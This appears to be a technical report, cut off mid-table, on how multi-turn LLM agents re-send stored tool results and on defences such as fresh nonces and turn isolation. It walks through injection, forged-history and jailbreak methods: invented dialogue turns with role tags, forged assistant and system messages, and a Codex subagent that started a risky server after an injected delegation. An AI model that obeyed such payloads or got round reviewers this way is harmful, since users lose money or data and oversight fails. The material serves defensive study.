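# Replayed tool results in multi-turn LLM agents: fresh nonces, turn isolation and the integrity of conversation history

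## How a multi-turn agent rebuilds its context, and what replay means there

An LLM agent is a program that lets a large language model (LLM) use tools to work on a task. The program sends text to the model, which returns either a reply or a request to run a tool. If the model requests a tool, the program runs it and sends back the result. That result is often text written by a stranger, such as a web page, an email or a file, and the model may follow instructions the stranger has put in it. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, described this attack as indirect prompt injection. The attacker has no access to the conversation but plants instructions, called the payload, in data that the application is likely to retrieve. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) distinguishes this from direct prompt injection, in which the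 attacker controls all or part of the input to the agent.

A payload that the attacker sent once will usually reach the model many times, because of the way an agent assembles the model's input.

### The transcript and the model call

The model keeps nothing between calls. Anthropic's developer interface, the Messages API, is stateless by default, so *Using the Messages API* tells developers to send the full conversation history with each request. OpenAI likewise describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless". The application provides continuity by storing a transcript, the sequence of system, user, assistant and tool messages. Before every call it re-renders the transcript, which means it builds the model's input from it again.

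OpenAI and Anthropic can now store the transcript on their own servers. A developer who uses OpenAI's Conversations API sends only the new message, and OpenAI supplies the earlier messages, tool calls and tool outputs. Anthropic has a similar feature in beta, message threads, which expire five minutes after the last request. The model still reads almost the same input as it would if the developer stored the transcript. When a developer chains responses by ID, OpenAI still bills all the earlier input tokens as input, although a provider can often reuse its processing of an unchanged beginning (prefix caching).

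Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the loop for tools that the developer's own code runs. The application sends the user's message and a list of tools. The model stops and asks for one of the tools. The application runs it and sends a new request containing the original messages, the model's response and the tool result. This repeats until the model stops asking for tools. In this report, a step is one model call, and a turn is one user message plus all the steps the agent takes to answer it. OpenAI's *Function calling* instead uses "turn" for a single model response.

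In *AgentSentry*, a proposed defence against indirect injection, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) write the same loop as two functions. The model maps the context *c* to an action, *a* = T_LLM(*c*), and the runtime produces the next context, T_int(*a*, *c*), by appending whatever the tools returned. Because T_int only appends, text that enters *c* at one step is still there at the next.

OpenAI and Anthropic format tool results differently. In OpenAI's Chat Completions interface, a result is a message with the role "tool", and in its Responses interface it is an item called function_call_output. Both carry the identifier of the call they answer. Anthropic has no tool role. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* specifies a tool_result block inside a "user" message, also with the identifier of the call. The API returns an error if text comes before the block in that message.

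The message types matter because the model receives a single sequence of tokens. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how special tokens mark the types in this sequence and how providers train models to give system and user text more authority than tool text. It places a structured tool result at the lowest level of this hierarchy, even where the API carries it inside a user message. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* advises developers to put untrusted content only in tool results, because the same training has taught Claude to treat instructions there with scepticism. The tool-result label makes the model less likely to obey the text, but the model still reads it.

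### A supplier's email over three turns

Suppose an agent has access to its user's mail, calendar and bank account. In turn 1 the user asks for a summary of an email from a supplier. The email contains an invoice and a payload, which is an instruction for any AI assistant that handles the invoice to pay into a different account. In turn 2 the user asks the agent to move a meeting. In turn 3 the user asks it to pay the invoice.

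Anthropic explains the risks of browser agents with a similar case, in which an apparent vendor inquiry contains instructions, hidden in white text, to forward confidential mail before drafting the replies the user wanted. The harm in that case is immediate, whereas the supplier's payload has no effect until turn 3.

The table shows the input across the three turns, assuming that each turn needs one tool call and so two steps. The numbers give the order of the messages in the transcript.

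| Model call | Messages added since the previous call | Messages in the input | Email in the input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 1, step 1 | 1: system instructions; 2: user's request for a summary | 1–2 | No |
| Turn 1, step 2 | 3: model's call to the mail tool; 4: tool result with the email and its payload | 1–4 | Yes |
| Turn 2, step 1 | 5: model's summary; 6: user's request to move a meeting | 1–6 | Yes |
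| Turn 2, step 2 | 7: model's call to the calendar tool; 8: tool result with the new time | 1–8 | Yes |
| Turn 3, step 1 | 9: model's confirmation; 10: user's request to pay the invoice | 1–10 | Yes |
| Turn 3, step 2 | 11: model's call to the payment tool; 12: tool result with the receipt | 1–12 | Yes |

The attacker sent one email, and the application included it in five of the six model calls. The most important call is the first step of turn 3, where the model has to fill in an account number. The user has asked for a payment by then, so a payment alone doesn't indicate an attack. Zhang and colleagues call this a source-attribution problem, in which the same pending action may be a legitimate continuation of the user's request or may depend on an instruction in a document the agent retrieved. The supplier's case is partly both, since the user wants the invoice paid and only the account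 number comes from the attacker. The agent also has a good reason to go back to message 4, because it contains the amount and the invoice number as well as the payload.

### Replay in network protocols

The word "replay" comes from the study of cryptographic protocols. Syverson's *A Taxonomy of Replay Attacks* (1994) defines it as capturing a message, or part of one, and using it later. In his opening example, Ann signs a bank transfer request with a key that only she knows, and a machine checks the signature and moves the money. Eve cannot produce such a request, but she can copy Ann's and send it again, and the machine moves the money a second time. Stronger encryption does not prevent this, because the copied request still has Ann's valid signature.

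The three usual defenses against replay are timestamps, sequence numbers and random numbers. CSA Group, the Canadian standards body, lists them in its adoption of the international standard ISO/IEC 9798-4 and says each can stop a receiver from accepting valid authentication data late or more than once. A receiver can use timestamps to reject old messages if the two clocks roughly agree. If messages are numbered, it rejects any number it has already passed. It can also reject any nonce, a random value meant for a single use, that it has seen before. The textbook section *Authentication Protocols* notes that this requires a growing record of past nonces, and suggests adding a timestamp so that each nonce need be unique only within a certain span of time.

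According to Syverson, a mechanism that tests only freshness works against what he calls classic replays, where the copy may come from a protocol run that ended long ago. It does not stop a copy from another run still in progress, or from earlier in the same run. All of these mechanisms also need a receiver that stores some state, or at least has a clock, and that rejects whatever fails the test. A stateless model does not meet these requirements, so in an agent any such check has to sit in the application or in the service behind a tool.

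### Four meanings of replay in agents

Writers on agents use "replay" loosely. OpenAI's guide to conversation state calls the ordinary resending of earlier items "replaying" output, and Zhang and colleagues use the term for test runs in which their defence restores an earlier state of the agent and tries the next action again. Neither use describes an attack. The term has four other meanings, which differ in who acts and what that person has to control.

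A **carried-over payload** reaches the model again because its tool result is still in the transcript, as with the supplier's email in turn 3. The attacker sends the email once, and the application repeats it. The attacker needs very little control. In the threat model of Zhang and colleagues, the attacker can only write to places that the agent may later read, such as an inbox, a web page, a shared document or a calendar entry, and cannot touch the user's request, the local runtime, the system prompt, the tool definitions or the model provider. The model receives an authentic tool result, correctly labelled and in its proper place. Nobody has captured or altered anything, so this only slightly resembles Eve's attack. The nearest category in Syverson's scheme is a message that recurs within its own run, a kind of replay that freshness tests do not catch.

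Some applications put a fixed marker before and after untrusted text and tell the model that everything between the two is data. In marker reuse, an attacker who has learned the marker from an earlier request writes it into a new email. The supplier's message would then contain a false closing marker, followed by the instruction about the account. To the model, the untrusted text would seem to end there, with the instruction outside it. The attacker needs the same access as before and must also know the marker, perhaps from published code or from a reply in which the agent quoted its own input. Anthropic warns of a similar attack, in which the attacker closes a quotation mark or a tag to "break out" of the data. It recommends writing untrusted text as a JSON string, because JSON's escaping rules prevent this. The false marker doesn't change the API's message type, so the whole email is still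 labelled as a tool result.

In a **forged history** attack, someone inserts or alters messages so that they seem to come from an earlier turn. Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom (2026) point out in *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* that when an application stores the history and feeds it back at every turn, others may be able to write to that store. The possible forgers they list include anyone with access to the store, a compromised layer of software between the store and the model, and a memory that several agents share. In the running example, the forger might add a user message to turn 1 that reads as if the user had checked and approved the new account number. The Messages API accepts assistant messages written by the developer, which Anthropic documents as a normal feature, so the model cannot distinguish a made-up message from a real one. Giovanny and colleagues classify attacks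 by where they land. In their terms, forged history changes the storage layer, whereas a carried-over payload such as the supplier's email enters through the content layer and is stored unchanged.

He and colleagues found a case that falls between the two. When a coding agent hands a task to a subagent, its harness (the program around the model) starts a new context and enters the task as a user message, even if the wording came from a file that an attacker wrote. In their example, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 refused an instruction to start a server after recognizing that the server would let outsiders run commands. In a second run, the attacker's text instructed the agent to delegate the task instead. The subagent received the same request as a user message and started the server. With automatic permission review switched on, the reviewing model rated the action as high risk but allowed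 it on the ground that "the user explicitly approved this exact action". The harness had created the false history itself while rebuilding the context, without anyone breaking into the store.

**Authorisation reuse** is Eve's attack in a new setting: someone presents a genuine signed message, approval or token a second time, or somewhere it was not issued for. The attacker needs a copy and a way to submit it to the system that checks it. If the user's approval in turn 3 is a signed token, and the payment service does not record which tokens it has honoured, an attacker can submit a copy and make the service pay the supplier twice. The reuse may never appear in the model's context, because the check happens elsewhere. In a recent example, a paper highlighted by Willison (2026) reports that the model providers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google return encrypted reasoning blocks to their clients and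 accepted those blocks again in other sessions, from other users and for other models.

### The two proposed remedies

One proposal is to put a fresh nonce into the boundary markers. When the mail tool returns the supplier's email, the application generates a random value, writes it into the markers before and after the text, and tells the model that the text between them is data and carries no instructions. The supplier wrote the email before the value existed, so could not have included it. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* proposes a changing prompt of this sort, called a "polymorphic prompt". The developer also has to choose the nonce scope, meaning whether one value is used for the whole session, for one stored message, or for a single request. In turn 3 the model still receives messages 1 to 10, with markers around the email.

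The other proposal is turn isolation, which keeps the raw tool results of one turn out of the model's input in later turns. The email is in the input while the agent writes its summary in turn 1, but the application leaves it out from turn 2 onwards. Because each tool result belongs to a particular call, the application would either drop the call (message 3) along with the result (message 4) or replace the email with a short placeholder. The user's messages and the agent's replies remain. When the user asks for the payment in turn 3, the agent works from its turn 1 summary, and if the summary does not give the amount, it has to open the email again.

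## What nonces and turn isolation can guarantee in principle

A fresh nonce makes a boundary hard to forge, whereas turn isolation removes the text inside that boundary. Most of what each defense can do against the four kinds of replay follows from this difference and can be deduced from the designs alone.

### Why the value should come after the text

Suppose the application puts a random value into the markers around the supplier's email. To end the marked region early, the supplier would have to include that value in the email. He cannot do so if the application draws the value after the email has arrived, because he can no longer change the text. This holds even if he knows the wrapping code, the exact wording of the markers and every value used before. If the application draws the value earlier, say at the start of the session, the value already exists while he is writing, so the protection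 depends on keeping it secret.

OpenSkyNet's *external-content.ts*, a source file from an agent program, follows the safe order. Its wrapping function takes the content, removes anything that resembles one of its own markers, and only then draws eight random bytes as an ID for both the opening and closing markers. Dorzhiev and Liu (2026), in *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, generate longer values by hashing a timestamp, a session identifier and 16 random bytes with SHA-256 and keeping the first 24 hexadecimal characters, or 96 bits. They use a different prefix for each marker, so someone who sees only the opening marker cannot work out the closing one, whereas OpenSkyNet's opening marker reveals it. Dorzhiev and Liu wrap user input rather than stored tool results, but their construction would work for either.

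A single guess has a 1 in 1.8 × 10^19 chance of matching a 64-bit nonce and a 1 in 7.9 × 10^28 chance of matching a 96-bit one. An attacker can put many guesses into one email. A thousand OpenSkyNet closing markers take up about 58,000 characters, and a million emails of that size would together have about a 1 in 18 billion chance of matching a 64-bit nonce, so 64 bits are enough in practice. Against 96 bits, the chance would be 1 in 7.9 × 10^19. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested much shorter nonces, of six characters, on field names. If the characters are lowercase letters and digits, there are only about 2.2 billion possible nonces, and a thousand guesses per email would succeed about once in 2.2 million emails.

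These odds assume that the reader compares markers character by character, as a parser does, but a language model does not. Choi and colleagues found that models often accept a wrong delimiter, such as a dollar sign where JSON requires a quotation mark, although they seldom accepted a wrong nonce in the same tests. OpenSkyNet's filter allows for this by also catching imitations with spaces in place of underscores, look-alike Unicode brackets or invisible characters in the middle. But it cleans only the message body, and the sender's name and the subject line are inserted between the markers unfiltered.

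### How long one value stays in use

A marker stops being secret once the model has read it, since the model can copy it into a reply or into the arguments of a tool call, such as the body of an outgoing email, a search query or a web address. An attacker can cause this with a payload that tells the agent to quote the whole message and everything around it. Dorzhiev and Liu's version of this request worked in every trial, with both fixed and fresh markers. Models may also copy markers unprompted, which is presumably why the developers of OpenClaw, an agent program that connects a model to chat services, added code in its *Gateway/Chat UI* to strip marker text from outgoing chat messages. A filter on chat messages does not remove markers from tool calls.

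What a later payload gains from a leaked marker depends on the nonce scope.

If a session uses the same nonce throughout, an attacker needs one leak and one more message. The supplier's first email gets the agent to quote the nonce back to him, and his second can then use it to close the marked region early.

If each stored message has its own nonce, the application generates the nonce when a tool result arrives and stores it with that result. The marker from message 4 cannot close a later email, because that email has a different nonce. At most, the supplier can include text in his second email that looks like another copy of message 4, with a genuine ID and different contents. A strict reader would still treat that text as part of the second email, and message 4 was untrusted anyway.

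With one value per request, the application regenerates every marker before each model call, so a leaked marker is useless in the next call. Salesforce's *Use Random Sequence Enclosures and Prompt Sandwiching* advises this, and Dorzhiev and Liu do it too. For tool results, it adds little to using one value per message, because both methods generate the value after the text has arrived. It helps in one more case, when someone can alter a stored message after its marker has become known.

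If a nonce has request scope, the rendered transcript changes on every call, starting at the first tool result, or at the very top if the system prompt names the nonce. A prefix cache is of little use after that point. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a stricter constraint on some models, a check on thinking blocks, which are the encrypted records of the model's reasoning that the application sends back with the history. If anything before a block has changed, the API rejects the request, or drops the reasoning if the developer has chosen that option. According to a help page with the same title, the check applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and to accounts created since August 31, 2026 on four other models.

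The table gives the result for each kind of replay, on the assumption that the model matches markers exactly.

| Kind of replay | One value per session | One value per stored message | One value per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carried-over payload | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Marker reuse | Stops it until the value leaks, then fails for the rest of the session | Stops it; an old value cannot close a new message | Stops it; the value expires with the call |
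| Forged history | No effect on an inserted message; a forger who knows the value can also break out of a wrapped one | No effect on an inserted message; a forger who can edit a wrapped message and knows its value can break out of it | No effect on an inserted message; edited text cannot break out of its markers |
| Authorisation reuse | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| *Same rendering on every call?* | Yes | Yes | No |

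Markers cannot stop an inserted user message because it sits outside any marker, just as genuine user messages do. Forged turns inside a tool result are also hard to stop. *ChatInject* (2025) reports that ordinary data delimiters did not stop text that imitated the model's own role tags. According to *Nameless Tokenization* (2026), an instruction to treat the text as data stopped plain injections on some models but did not stop forged turns. Removing the reserved role identifiers stopped the forged turns.

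The application can detect an inserted message by checking a MAC on each message before it renders the transcript. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, compute the MAC from the session, a counter that never repeats, the text and its origin. A replayed genuine turn still has a valid MAC, so they also commit to the complete list of turns in order. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (2026) includes a sequence number in the signature on each tool call for the same purpose.

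Authorisation reuse happens at the payment service, which never sees the markers. The service's record of used nonces helps prevent it only if each nonce is part of the signed approval. Otherwise, as *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) points out, an attacker could attach a fresh nonce to an old proof. This kind of nonce doesn't have to change the transcript. In *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a scheme for checking a provider's computations, the client chooses a new nonce of at least 128 bits for every request, and separate digests confirm that the earlier history renders exactly as before.

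*TRAP* (Zhi, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a case between forged history and authorisation reuse. An agent working on cancelling order 2941 receives the genuine status of order 1837 and cancels 1837 instead. A fresh marker would not prevent this, because the application would wrap the wrong result in one too. Turn isolation would not remove the result either, because it arrives in the current turn. The application can keep the wrong result from the model by checking its call ID against the pending call. A single-use ticket lets the model read the result but blocks the action. *TRAP* compares these checks with one another, but does not compare markers with turn isolation.

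### A marker the application can compute again

The per-message scope keeps the rendering stable if the application stores each marker. It can also compute the marker when it needs it:

marker = first 96 bits of HMAC-SHA256(*key*, *session id*, *message id*)

The same inputs always give the same marker, so message 4 has the same marker in turn 3 as in turn 1. Nobody can predict a marker without the key, even if they know both identifiers and have seen other messages' markers. The application should encode the inputs unambiguously, for instance by putting each one's length in front of it. If it only joined the identifiers together, session 1, message 23 and session 12, message 3 would both become "123" and share a marker.

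This design can't rely on the marker being created after the text arrives, because the identifiers may determine the marker before the text exists. It is safe as long as no marker leaves the application before its text has arrived. A retry can break that condition: if a tool returns one result, the marker leaks, and a second attempt under the same message ID returns different text, the attacker may have written the second text knowing the marker. Adding a hash of the text to the HMAC's inputs fixes this, because the attacker would then have to write a text that contains the marker computed from that same text, without having the key.

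*FATH* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) already uses HMAC tags in prompts. It generates five for each query, including one each for the user's instruction, external text and the authorised answer. The application returns only what the model writes inside the authorised-answer tag. The tags change with every query, so they do not give a stable rendering. Dorzhiev and Liu also recommend HMAC, because anyone who finds the inputs to their plain hash in a log can reproduce the markers. In all these designs, the model verifies nothing because it has no key and does not compute the function, so it processes an HMAC marker like any other random-looking string.

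For most applications, a random value stored beside the message seems a better choice than an HMAC marker, since it does the same job with no key to protect. The simplest way to store it is to save the text already wrapped in its markers. An HMAC marker is useful where the transcript format can't hold another field, or where people outside the application can read the store but should not learn the markers. But one leaked key exposes every marker in every session, and a new key changes how old sessions are rendered unless the application records which key each one used. Copying a session to a new ID also changes all its HMAC markers, while stored values stay the same.

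OpenClaw's *Transcript hygiene* documents a related method that does not rely on secrecy. When one session sends a message to another, OpenClaw labels it as coming from an agent, not the user. For older messages that have only the metadata, it adds the label each time it rebuilds the context.

### The same email inside a new boundary

None of this affects a carried-over payload. In turn 3 the application takes message 4 from the transcript, puts markers around it and presents the same text to the model again. The payload can succeed without breaking out of the boundary, because the model may follow it even though it is correctly labelled as untrusted. As Wang and colleagues explain, a rule to ignore instructions in the data contradicts an instruction in the data to ignore earlier rules, and the boundary does not determine which one the model will follow.

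Let *p* be the probability that the model follows the payload in one call. Experiments would have to show whether markers lower *p*, but replacing a marker value that the attacker never learned does not lower it further. If the calls were independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* calls would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 1 per cent, this is 4.9 per cent over the five calls that contain the supplier's email and about 39 per cent over fifty. Real calls are not independent, since most of the input is the same each time, and the danger is greatest in the call where the user wants a payment. The formula still shows how the two remedies differ, since markers may reduce *p* while turn isolation reduces *n*.

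The rule that marked text is only data can also help an attacker. An email that gives new bank details contains no instruction, so an agent that uses those details as data follows the rule. In the attacks Choi and colleagues study, the agent likewise continues with the user's task but uses data from the attacker.

### Forms of turn isolation

The simplest form of turn isolation is to **drop the result**. At the end of turn 1, the application replaces the text of the email with a placeholder. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) does this in agents for scientific work, mainly to save space. It keeps every tool result in a complete log and builds the model's input from that log, where a short "tombstone" can replace a result. The message stays in position because providers reject a conversation with a tool call that has no result. The agent can fetch the full text again at any time, which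 would also bring back any payload in it.

The application can also **replace the result with typed fields**, keeping the amount, due date, invoice number and account number and discarding the rest of the email. An instruction can't fit in a number field, though it could still get through in a free-text field for remarks. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) applies a related idea at every step, using a module between the tool and the model to process each result before passing it on.

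In the third form, the application has another model call **read the email in a separate context** and answer a question about it. The main agent keeps only the answer. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) describes the mechanism needed for this in the evaluation framework Inspect. Each sub-agent starts with a fresh state, and its only user message is the string that the main agent passes to it. The sub-agent therefore cannot see the original task, so it has less information to help it notice that something is wrong.

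Typed fields and separate contexts can both take effect before the raw text enters the main transcript, so nothing needs to be changed later. Dropping a result afterwards alters the history once. Anthropic's check on thinking blocks treats this as an edit if the client drops the result, but not if Anthropic's server clears old tool results, because the check compares the conversation as the client sent it.

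If the text is gone and nothing derived from it remains, the guarantee is strong. Fei and colleagues prove a version of it for programs that read a summary and write a policy for what the agent may do. Suppose the summary has dropped the attacker's account number, which has *h* bits of randomness. A policy of *ℓ* characters contains at most *ℓ*² different substrings, so the probability that it includes the number by chance is at most *ℓ*²/2^*h*. For a random 16-digit number and a 1,000-character policy, that limit is 1 in 10 billion. The same calculation applies to anything the agent writes in turn 3.

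### What still crosses into the next turn

In practice, something derived from the text nearly always remains. The assistant's answers stay in the transcript. If the summary in turn 1 mentions the new account number, the model reads it in turn 3 as part of its own earlier reply, without a marker or a tool-result label. *DRIFT* (2025) describes an agent that made all the right tool calls but still put risky content from hotel reviews into its final answer. The arguments of tool calls stay too. If an agent creates a payment reminder in turn 1 with the account number in the title, the number remains in that tool call after the application drops the results.

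Summaries can even give the attacker's text more authority. Long-running agents summarise their earlier turns when the transcript nears the model's limit, and in all 1,108 automatic compactions that Fei and colleagues recorded in Claude Code and Codex, the summary was inserted as a user message. Text that arrived with the lowest authority can therefore return with the user's authority. OpenClaw's *fix(security): harden untrusted web tool transcripts* closes part of this route by removing a details field of tool results from the input to both the model and the summariser. The developers' stated aim was to reduce "prompt-injection replay risk". Summaries can also go wrong without an attacker. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, tested two small models and found permissions that the record did not support in 0.1 and 1.3 per cent of their summaries, and unsupported restrictions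 in 1.2 and 2.4 per cent.

Memory and files last longer than the conversation. Fei and colleagues mention project instruction files, which an agent can edit and the program loads as a user message in the next session. An email saved to disk in turn 1 comes back as a new tool result when the agent opens the file. Thinking blocks may also repeat parts of the email, since the model wrote them with the email in its context. The application cannot inspect these blocks for a payload because they are encrypted.

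Typed fields narrow these channels but don't ensure that the values are true. For example, a field that accepts only valid account numbers will still accept an attacker's. Choi and colleagues make the same objection to designs in which a quarantined model reads the untrusted text, because that model can return a value the attacker chose, which the main model then puts into a tool call.

Better summaries cannot fully solve this, as Fei and colleagues show with a second proof. Let *p*_L be the probability that the system permits a payment to the account named in a record when a legitimate sender wrote the record, and *p*_A the same probability when the attacker wrote it. For any system that sees only the text and not who wrote which part,

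*p*_L − *p*_A ≤ TV(*P*_L, *P*_A).

The right-hand side is the total variation distance between the distributions of what the system reads in the two cases. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If a forged invoice follows the format of genuine ones and contains equally plausible values, the distance is close to 0, and the system accepts the forged invoice about as often as a genuine one.

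Turn isolation also does not protect the agent until the turn ends. In turn 1, the email is in the input of every step after the agent opens it, and a coding agent may take dozens of steps in one turn. If the user had asked the agent in a single message to read the email and pay the invoice, the whole attack would have fitted into one turn. The methods in *DRIFT* and *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* avoid this gap if they recognise the payload, because they act on each tool result as it arrives.

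### The supplier's email under both remedies

A fresh marker around message 4 stops the supplier from making his instruction appear to be outside the email, but the instruction is still in the input when the model fills in the account number in turn 3.

With turn isolation, the email is in only one of the six calls, the second step of turn 1, provided that the summary contains everything the payment needs. If the summary gives the attacker's account, the agent pays into it in turn 3 without any email in its context. If the summary gives no account, the agent has to open the email again, which adds a step and puts the email in three of seven calls, including the one that writes the payment order. The attack fails if the summary happens to give the genuine account from the invoice and leaves out the instruction, but isolation does not ensure this.

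An application can use markers in the turns where the agent reads the email and isolation afterwards, which reduces both *p* and *n*. It still cannot tell whose account number it has, because the user said only to pay the invoice and the number came from the document. Fei and colleagues show that for a value like that, even authenticated user messages don't help, and an authorizer can separate forged documents from genuine lookalikes only by authenticating their source. For example, the application could use a trusted tool to get the account number from the user's own list of suppliers instead of the email.

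## Attacks on conversation state: experiments and a survey of live websites

An attacker can forge history by imitating the structure of a conversation inside a message he is allowed to send, or by writing to the history itself with the real role labels. Researchers have tested both methods. They have also found programs that move text the attacker actually wrote from a low-trust message into a higher-trust one.

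### Imitated turns in a user message

Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, assumed an attacker who can type into a chat window but cannot edit earlier messages. The model receives the stored history and the new message as one text, and infers the roles from the text as a whole rather than parsing the role tags strictly, as a program would. A user message laid out like a dialogue can therefore pass for earlier turns even if its tags differ from the official ones, so blocking the official tags, as OpenAI did with an error message, does not prevent the attack.

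To find layouts that worked on a model whose format they did not know, Wei and colleagues had a second language model propose templates and repeatedly vary the best ones. Their test uses two unrelated dialogues. The first is the genuine conversation, and the attacker's message contains the second. The researchers then ask the model to repeat its last response. For an answer *a* and an expected message *m*, the score is

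*S*(*a*, *m*) = |tokens(*a*) ∩ tokens(*m*)| / |tokens(*m*)|,

which is the share of the message's tokens that appear in the answer. The injection succeeds if the score is above 0.5 for the invented response and below 0.5 for the genuine one.

They then applied the method to requests that models normally refuse, using invented turns in which the assistant had already agreed or answered similar requests. The highest success rates were 98 per cent on GPT-3.5, 97 per cent on Llama-2 and 86 per cent on Llama-3, all of which are now old models. *Dialogue Injection Attack* (2025) reports 89 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B and 82 per cent on GPT-4o for a similar method. Those figures are for up to ten queries, so the rate for a single attempt is presumably lower.

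Both works study jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker and wants the model to break its provider's rules. The supplier in the running example is instead a third party whose text arrives through a tool.

### Imitated turns in a tool result

*ChatInject* tests the technique from the supplier's position. His email arrives all at once, so he can't converse with the agent and has to write both sides of a conversation in advance. In the invented dialogue, a user asks about a task, an assistant explains why it requires a further step, and the user agrees to that step. Role tags copied from the model's own chat template make the dialogue look like a series of separate messages.

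The experiment compared four payloads. The malicious instruction appeared alone or inside a seven-turn dialogue, each as plain text or with role tags. GPT-4.1 wrote the dialogues and the researchers reviewed them by hand. They ran the payloads on two agent benchmarks, InjecAgent and the Slack, travel and banking tasks from AgentDojo. The table gives average attack success rates for six open-weight models: Qwen-3, GPT-oss, Llama-4, GLM-4.5, Kimi-K2 and Grok-2.

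| Payload in the tool result | InjecAgent | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction, plain text | 15.13% | 5.18% |
| Instruction, role tags | 45.90% | 32.05% |
| Dialogue, plain text | 7.72% | 19.97% |
| Dialogue, role tags | 52.33% | 38.97% |

The role tags account for most of the increase. An invented dialogue in plain text raised the success rate on AgentDojo but halved it on InjecAgent. Even with tags, the dialogue could lower the rate. For Kimi-K2 on AgentDojo, the rate fell from 29.3 per cent with a tagged instruction alone to 13.9 per cent with a tagged dialogue.

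The effect of the tags also varied widely between models. On InjecAgent, they raised the attack success rate from 0 to 57.3 per cent for GLM-4.5, but only from 16.5 to 17.7 per cent for Grok-2. *ChatInject* attributes the small change to the weak role delimiters in Grok-2's template, which give the attacker less to imitate. Agents also completed fewer of the user's tasks on AgentDojo, where the average share fell from 46 per cent with the plain instruction to 33 per cent with the tagged one.

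GPT-4o, Grok-3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are closed models with secret templates, but payloads with another model's tags still worked on them. In tests across models, the attack succeeded more often when the borrowed template resembled the target's own. An attacker who did not know the target model could also combine several templates. Defences that add instructions to the prompt had little effect, particularly against the dialogue version. The attack also survived small changes to the tags that would get past a rule-based filter, so a tokenizer that removes the reserved role tokens would stop exact copies but not necessarily close imitations.

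In these tests, the payload takes effect in the same turn the agent reads it, so the earlier turns it describes never happened. In a longer conversation, the tool result would stay in the transcript, and the invented dialogue would also become a carried-over payload. *ChatInject* did not measure how often the attack succeeds in that case.

### Histories that the client supplies

An attacker who can write the history directly doesn't need imitation. In *Trojan Horse Prompting*, Duan and Qian (2025) consider an attacker with ordinary access to a provider's API, who can send any list of messages. The attacker writes one message under the model's own role, in which the model seems to have accepted a forbidden request, then adds a harmless user message telling the model to go ahead. They targeted an image-generating version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

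Duan and Qian explain the attack by what they call asymmetric safety alignment. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests from users, but the assistant messages in its training data are nearly all safe, so it is never trained to distrust text in the assistant role. This is plausible, but their paper provides little evidence for it. They claim a higher success rate than established jailbreaks but give no figure, their results section consists of a few sample images, and their discussion section reads only "Work in progress". A proper test would put the same text in the user and assistant roles and compare the results.

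In a related attack, the client writes the beginning of the model's next reply. According to Kien Do of TrendAI Research, OpenAI and AWS Bedrock block such requests, as does Anthropic for Claude 4.6, but other providers accept them. A check on message order would not catch Duan and Qian's forgery, because the forged message appears before the user's last message, where a real reply would.

### Chatbot plugins on 10,417 websites

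The person who can write the conversation history is often an ordinary website visitor. In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) studied 17 plugins that small businesses and other organisations use to add a chatbot to their sites. The paper was accepted for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy.

Some of the 17 plugins store the conversation on a server, with the model provider or in an open connection to the browser. Eight store it in the visitor's browser, which sends some or all of it back with every new message. None of the eight checks that this history is what the chatbot produced, so a visitor can edit it before the request leaves the browser. All eight accept forged assistant messages, and seven also accept forged system messages, which the model reads alongside the site owner's real instructions. The owner cannot see the forgery in the plugin's dashboard.

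Seven of the 17 plugins studied are for WordPress, the most widely used system for building websites. Kaya and colleagues searched its plugin directory for "ChatGPT Chatbot", which gave 116 results, and excluded any that had fewer than 50 installations, did not use a language model, only generated content, would not run reliably in a local test or could not be customised with the site's own data. They found the other ten, which work on any site, through search engines and comparison articles. The study did not cover large enterprise products such as Zendesk and Intercom.

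Each plugin leaves a recognisable marker in a page's HTML. The researchers looked for these markers in the August 2024 release of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that covered 38.3 million domains, and found them on 10,417 sites. By April 2025 the number had risen to 17,474.

Not every site with a marker has a working chatbot. Of 200 randomly chosen sites that the researchers visited in September 2024, 125 had one. The others had often run out of OpenAI credit or had the plugin switched off. The eight vulnerable plugins were on about 8,000 of the 10,417 sites, but the number of working chatbots open to attack was probably well below 8,000. One plugin, which the paper calls P1, accounted for about half of the vulnerable sites.

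Kaya and colleagues tried to obtain the system prompt from 300 randomly selected chatbots on live websites that used P1. A plain request worked on 1 per cent of them, compared with 56 per cent when the researchers forged a system message and 55 per cent when they forged an assistant message. At least one method worked on 219 sites. The researchers had no access to the real prompts, so they counted a success when a reply contained at least three sentences that read like instructions to a chatbot. They gave site owners ways to opt out and reported the flaw to P1's developer.

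Some of the jump from 1 to 56 per cent may come from the wording of the forged message rather than the forgery itself. The forged message told the chatbot that engineers were debugging it, whereas the plain request only asked for the prompt.

**The controlled experiments.** For a fairer comparison, Kaya and colleagues locally simulated a chatbot for a shop that sells water bottles and gave it the same attack instruction as a system, assistant or user message. They tried to make it reveal its system prompt, write computer code, and send a notification containing the attacker's link to a company-wide Slack channel. Only the third goal requires a tool. They tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with three increasingly strict system prompts, running each combination ten times. Only OpenAI's five models accept system messages in the middle of a conversation. The table averages the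 results over the three system prompts.

| Attacker's goal | Forged system message (5 models) | Forged assistant message (11 models) | Same instruction as a user message (11 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the system prompt | 58% | 40% | 10% |
| Write code | 61% | 38% | 3% |
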